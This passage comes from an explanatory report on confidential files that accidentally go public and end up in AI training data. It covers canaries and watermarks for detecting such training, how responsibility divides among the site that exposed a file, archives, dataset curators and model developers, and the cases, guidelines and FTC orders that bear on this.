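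### Canaries and statistical watermarks

An owner who can't see the developer's records can place a canary in a document in advance. A canary is a unique string that lets the owner trace any later appearance of it to that document. It can be a random code or a natural-looking detail, such as an invented contact name. The natural-looking detail is more likely to get past a filter that discards odd-looking text.

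If the canary turns up in a public dataset, somebody copied the document. Giving each recipient a version with a different canary can also show whose copy leaked. If a model produces the canary with its search tools off, the developer almost certainly trained on some copy of the document.

A canary can provide evidence that a model was trained on a document even if the model never outputs the canary. Suppose the owner of a contract generates 1,000 random codes, puts one in the contract and keeps the other 999 private. Later, the owner ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them, as for the exposure score. If the model wasn't trained on the contract, the planted code has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Because the owner chose the planted code at random, they don't need to find matching control documents, the hardest part of an ordinary membership test.

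A canary is hard to detect if the document containing it was rarely copied. Methods that prevent memorisation also stop canaries from working, so the most careful developers are the hardest to check this way. Failing to detect a canary is therefore weak evidence that the document wasn't used.

A statistical watermark spreads the evidence over many small choices of wording. The document's owner finds places where two phrases would work equally well, such as "begin" and "start", and uses a secret random key to choose between them. Later, the owner counts how often the model gives the chosen phrase a higher probability than the alternative. If the developer didn't train the model on the document, the expected share is 50%, even if the model usually gives some phrases a higher probability, because the choices were random.

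One document rarely has enough of these places. If it has 100, chance alone typically moves the number of matches by about 5 in either direction, which would hide a rise from 50 to 51. With 1,000 documents and 100,000 places, the same proportional rise would be from 50,000 to 51,000, while chance typically moves the number by only about 160. Watermarks therefore suit a publisher or a company with a large archive better than the owner of a single contract. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. Paraphrasing the text destroys most of the watermark.

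The owner must add a canary or watermark before the exposure, because a code added later won't appear in copies of the contract that crawlers have already made. The owner should also be able to prove when it made the random choice, for example by leaving the codes with a lawyer. Otherwise, the developer can object that the owner tried many strings on the model and picked one that happened to score well.

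A known marker could also help developers filter out confidential prose. People who write test questions for language models often include a fixed string so that developers can find the questions and exclude them from training. If companies put an agreed string in every confidential template, a simple search would find the documents that a detector can't recognise. The string would help only if developers chose to search for it, and a thief could use the same search to find confidential files.

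The invented contract contains no canary, and it is too late to add one. The nearest substitute is a random number already in the text, such as the supplier's bank account number, which the company can test with the exposure score. For its next contracts, the company could generate a set of random reference codes, print one on every page and keep the rest unused.

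## Who is responsible at each stage

The hypothetical contract spread from the company's website to three other sites and an archive, and a developer may since have trained a model on it. A different party could have stopped it at each step. Arguments about responsibility often go unresolved because one party is discussing whose mistake it was while another wants to know who will repair the damage.

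### The party that exposed the file

In December 2025 the OBR (2025) admitted that it had "inadvertently made it possible" to read its forecast early. A web developer had uploaded the file, but the review the OBR published that day placed ultimate responsibility on the office's leadership over the years. The OBR knew the forecast was secret, and a working login would have protected it.

This view is harder to apply when the person harmed didn't make the mistake. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) describes a Californian artist, known as Lapine, who has a genetic condition. In 2013 her surgeon photographed her face before and after procedures, and she signed a form allowing only private use of the pictures. He died in 2018. In 2022 she uploaded a recent photograph of herself to Have I Been Trained, a site that searches the LAION-5B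 dataset by image, and found two of the surgeon's pictures. While checking her story, Ars Technica found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset.

Lapine suspects that someone took the pictures from the surgeon's files after his death. According to Scientific American, it is impossible to know exactly how such images got into the dataset. When a friend of Lapine's asked LAION, the nonprofit that compiled the dataset, how to remove the pictures, the engineer Romain Beaumont answered that the best way was to ask the hosting website to take them down. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets* similarly argued that nobody should have posted the pictures.

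That may be right about the original mistake, but it did little to help Lapine. The surgeon was dead, and the hosting website may have had no connection with his practice. When someone asked about the copy at Stability AI, Beaumont suggested distributing a list of addresses that developers could choose to block. Such a list would also have told strangers where to find the photographs. LAION had a removal form, but only for Europeans, and only for pictures whose metadata included a name. Lapine's name was not linked to her pictures, so the form would not have helped her even if she had lived in Europe.

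Leon's argument that Common Crawl shouldn't have to redact access keys is more convincing, because the companies that issued the keys can cancel them. Those companies didn't expose the keys, so the party best able to repair the damage may have had no part in causing it.

### The developer that trains on the file

In a response to the UK government's consultation on copyright and AI, Common Crawl (2024) distinguished between collecting data and using it. It wants the law to protect the right to crawl and archive public pages, which happens at the "point of ingestion". It thinks that whoever uses the data, at the "point of application", should be responsible for obeying the law and honouring opt-outs.

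It argues that the archive has many uses besides AI. More than 10,000 academic papers cite it, and researchers have used it to track public health trends and misinformation. A developer also decides what its model is for, often earns money from it, and can check for new objections just before training, as the Apertus team did.

The argument fits published articles better than confidential files. Common Crawl's example is a publisher that offers articles free and later puts them behind a paywall. But the owner of a misconfigured file never wanted the public to read it. Even if every AI developer left the invented contract out of training, a competitor could still download the archive and read it there.

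Common Crawl also estimates that its archive supplies 70% to 90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. If so, deleting a file from the archive once would keep it out of many future datasets. If the file stays in the archive, each developer has to find and remove it separately.

Fortune (2024), in an article about photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, reported that Common Crawl's Skrenta likewise held LAION responsible for filtering what it took from its archive. If a patient followed both organisations' advice, Common Crawl would send them to LAION, and LAION would send them to a website whose owner might never reply.

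### The curator in the middle

Hong and colleagues place more of the responsibility on dataset curators. They describe a dataset as a funnel that gathers personal information from many websites and passes it on to many developers. They argue that fixing the dataset is more practical than fixing each model trained on it.

Suppose 1,000 teams use a dataset, and each has a 95% chance of finding and removing a particular medical record. On average, 50 teams will train on the record. If the curator searches instead, with the same chance of finding it, the average is still 50, because a failure affects all 1,000 teams. But the curator has to search only once, so it can search far more thoroughly.

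Curators often have little money. LAION described itself to Fortune as a "nonprofit, volunteer organization". CommonPool's curators meant their dataset for academic research, but Hong and colleagues point out that its licence also permits commercial use. They recommend more restrictive licences, though they admit that how to enforce them is an open question.

The law can also discourage curators from filtering. Hong and colleagues warn that a partial attempt, such as CommonPool's face blurring, shows that the curators knew about the risk, so a regulator could argue that they did too little. A curator that never checked its data would leave less evidence against itself. Regulators could avoid rewarding this by treating a failure to check as a more serious fault than incomplete filtering.

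Privacy law doesn't cover some curators. California's applies only to for-profit businesses, so it probably doesn't cover a university team, whereas Oregon's has covered many nonprofits since July 2025. The funnel argument doesn't apply to files that a large AI company collects with its own crawler, because that company is both curator and developer.

### Duties on both sides

Data protection authorities divide responsibility between websites and the people who copy from them. Twelve authorities issued a joint statement on scraping, the automated extraction of data from websites, in August 2023. Sixteen authorities, including those of Canada, the UK, Australia and Spain, later endorsed a second statement, the *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2024).

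The authorities expect websites to protect the personal information they host from unlawful scraping. Small companies have this duty too, and hiring a contractor doesn't remove it. Websites should publish only as much personal information as they can protect. Scrapers and AI developers must obey privacy law even when the information is public, and a website's permission in a contract doesn't by itself make scraping lawful.

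Many of the recommended defences, such as limiting how many profiles an account can visit in an hour, work best against mass scraping. The authorities admit that low-volume scraping can look like ordinary browsing, and a crawler needs only one visit to copy a confidential PDF. The statements also cover only personal data, so they wouldn't apply to the price in the invented contract.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since proposed a more exact division. Under EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July, responsibility depends on who decides why and how to use the data:

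- If a developer hires a scraper and gives it documented instructions, the developer is generally the controller, the party with the main duties under the GDPR.
- If a developer uses a dataset that somebody else has already scraped, each is responsible for its own processing. The scraper isn't, in principle, responsible for what the developer does.
- If they plan the scraping and the model together, they may be jointly responsible.

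A developer therefore can't excuse its own training by blaming the dataset. But the draft doesn't cover organisations that scrape data and hold it for others without intending to train models themselves. Common Crawl seems to be one, so its duties are unclear.

The EDPB recognises that people sometimes don't know their data is online, and says that a missing robots.txt file doesn't amount to consent. The Apertus team treated a missing file as permission. Under the draft, a developer that did this would still need a legal basis for using personal data and would have to consider what the people concerned could reasonably expect. A patient is unlikely to expect a record that a clinic posted by mistake to be used for AI training.

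Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* argues that turning a 30-year-old web standard into a legal barrier would create accidental monopolies. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has an interest in looser rules. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the draft's frank acknowledgement that developers may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it. The EDPB accepted comments until 30 October, so the final guidelines may differ from the draft.

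### Cost, knowledge, repair and profit

The table compares the parties by who could most easily have prevented the harm, who knew about the file, who can still repair the damage, and who profits.

| | Cost of prevention | Knowledge | Power to repair | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever exposed the file | Low: a login or a correct setting | Usually knows it is confidential, but not that it is open | Can close the source, but not recall copies | Usually none |
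| Web archive | High: billions of pages to screen | None until somebody writes | Can delete its own copy | None for a nonprofit, though AI companies may donate |
| Dataset curator | Moderate: one filter serves every user | Knows that sensitive files are likely, but not which ones | Can correct the published version | Often none |
| Model developer | High before a warning, low after one | None until somebody writes | Can change or withdraw the model | Revenue from the model |

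The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its costs, because that party then has a reason to take care. For an exposed file, that party is nearly always whoever exposed it. But his argument is about preventing harm, and a patient whose photograph is already in a dataset needs someone to repair the harm.

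Profit matters because a company that earns money from copied data can better afford to check it and to compensate people. But profit is weak evidence of fault, since a company can profit from a file it has no way to recognise. Nonprofits can also have links to the AI industry. Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the nonprofit Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023.

### A file open for an hour

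Suppose a company uploads its quarterly results an hour early, without linking to them, and a trader guesses the address. The company knew about the embargo and could have prevented the leak with a password. It can also do most of the repair by removing the file, clearing stored copies and releasing the results to everyone at once.

The trader may profit from the results, but AI companies probably won't, because the embargo will end long before anyone can train a model on them. Asking an archive or a developer to watch for such files would make little sense. A chatbot provider would share the responsibility only if its product kept quoting a stored copy after the company had asked the provider to stop.

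### A patient's record on a clinic's website

Suppose a clinic posts a patient's record by mistake, a curator includes it in a dataset, and a developer trains a model on it. The clinic could have prevented the exposure most easily, and it knew how sensitive the record was. But it can't remove the record from the dataset or the model, and it doesn't profit from either.

If the clinic were solely responsible, a patient whose clinic had closed would, much like Lapine, have nobody to ask. A more reasonable division would hold the clinic responsible for the exposure, and the curator and the developer each responsible for their own copies once they can identify them.

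The EDPB's draft comes close to this for health data and other sensitive information that EU law normally forbids companies to process. It draws on *GC and Others* (2019), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the search engine's duty begins when someone asks it to check a result.

The EDPB thinks similar reasoning could apply to a developer that collected sensitive data only incidentally and couldn't reliably detect it beforehand. The developer would still have to filter its sources, test whether people can extract sensitive data from the model, and monitor the model's output after release. It would also have to delete sensitive data from its datasets as soon as it identified any. A patient's request would be enough to require deletion if it gave a "plausible indication" that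 the data was sensitive, so she wouldn't have to prove how her record got online.

A person has to find out that a developer has her private photograph before she can ask for its removal. Lapine could find hers only because LAION-5B was open to searches. A developer that keeps its corpus secret will receive fewer removal requests, even if it holds the same photographs.

### A leak the developer knew about

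Suppose an employee leaks a company's pricing plan to a website. The company sends an AI developer the file's address and hash a month before training starts, and the developer trains on the plan anyway. The employee is still to blame for the leak, but the developer knew about the file and could easily have left it out.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this kind of question in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution for which

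B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose disclosure of the plan would cost the company $500,000, and training on it creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of disclosure. The expected loss, P × L, is then $500. Before the warning, the developer had no practical way to tell this plan from published ones. After the warning, an engineer can search for the address and hash at a cost of perhaps $100, so it is careless not to search.

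If the warning arrives after training, retraining without the plan would cost nearly $4 million, even for the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Under the formula, the developer wouldn't have to retrain to avoid an expected loss of $500, but it would have to add an output filter if one cost less than $500. An early warning therefore gives the developer a duty that it can easily carry out, and also the knowledge that a claim over confidential information requires.

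A developer that receives a warning about a document can set the file aside while it checks, even though there is a good argument against making every warning binding. A company could use a warning to keep evidence of its own wrongdoing out of models, and the developer may struggle to judge whether the public ought to know what a leaked document contains. But leaving one document out of billions hardly affects the model, and the developer can include it in a later model if the objection turns out to be unjustified.

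US law already sets a deadline for removing material after notice in one narrow area. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to Senate testimony by the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. The rule took effect on 19 May 2026 and doesn't apply to medical records or pricing plans in training datasets.

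Warnings also have to reach the right people. Under the GDPR, a party that erases personal data on request must tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A curator whose dataset anyone can download may not know who has downloaded it.

### Guidance and fines

Most regulatory action on AI scraping so far has been guidance and discussion. The sixteen authorities that issued the joint statement noted that they had developed their expectations without formal enforcement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies, describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). On 4 December, it announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been engaging with several global technology companies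 about AI agents and model training.

Regulators have fined both websites and scrapers. In 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million over Facebook features that had let outsiders scrape the details of about 533 million users. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI €20 million that year for scraping photographs of faces to build an identification service, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Hong and colleagues treat Clearview as a warning against assuming that public data is free to take. But Clearview collected faces on purpose, and a developer that accidentally collected one patient's photograph among billions of files would have a better defence.

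Companies that fail to protect data can also face orders without a fine. In a case reported in Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026), the FTC ordered a company to delete unnecessary data and improve its security after a breach involving the personal information of more than 10.1 million students. According to Alston & Bird, the company has 90 days to delete the data and must get outside security assessments for ten years.

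### Orders to delete models

The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. In 2019 it required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took that decision as a sign that regulators would be willing to have models deleted. The FTC issued similar orders against WW International in 2022, over children's data, and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over facial recognition in its shops.

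Such orders may now become rarer. On 30 March 2026, the FTC settled a case about the dating site OkCupid. *Three Million Dating Photos Trained a Facial Recognition AI* (Ho, 2026) explains that OkCupid had secretly given about three million users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, and that the settlement included no fine. According to ComplianceHub, Clarifai certified in April, about twelve years after receiving the photographs, that it had deleted them, then told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted every model trained on them.

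On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) suggested that the agency might abandon them. Hogan Lovells reports that the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review past orders and try to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. The agency has already set aside an order against the AI writing tool Rytr, although that case was about fake reviews, not training data.

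Deleting a model is easier to justify when the disputed data made up much of its training set. The invented contract would make up only one part in 1.5 billion of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Hong and colleagues cite Lee's argument that deleting a large model may be unnecessary because developers could prevent leaks through unlearning or further fine-tuning. They caution that fine-tuning can also make training data easier to extract.

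### Where no ruling applies

No published decision by a court or regulator appears to deal with a document that became public by accident and then entered a training corpus. Clearview scraped deliberately, while OkCupid and Everalbum misused their own customers' pictures. The song lyrics in GEMA's case against OpenAI were already published. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but users had posted that material themselves. Lapine's experience is closer, but it became known through a news story, not a judgment.

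A court would have to decide whether a crawler's operator did anything wrong by copying the file if the crawler obeyed robots.txt and the file required no login. It might also have to decide how specific a warning must be, and whether a developer must change a model that has never reproduced the text.

The company in the invented example would start at a disadvantage because it had itself linked to the contract. It would have a better case against a developer that received the four addresses and then trained a new model on the contract anyway. The company should therefore keep proof of what it sent to each developer and when.
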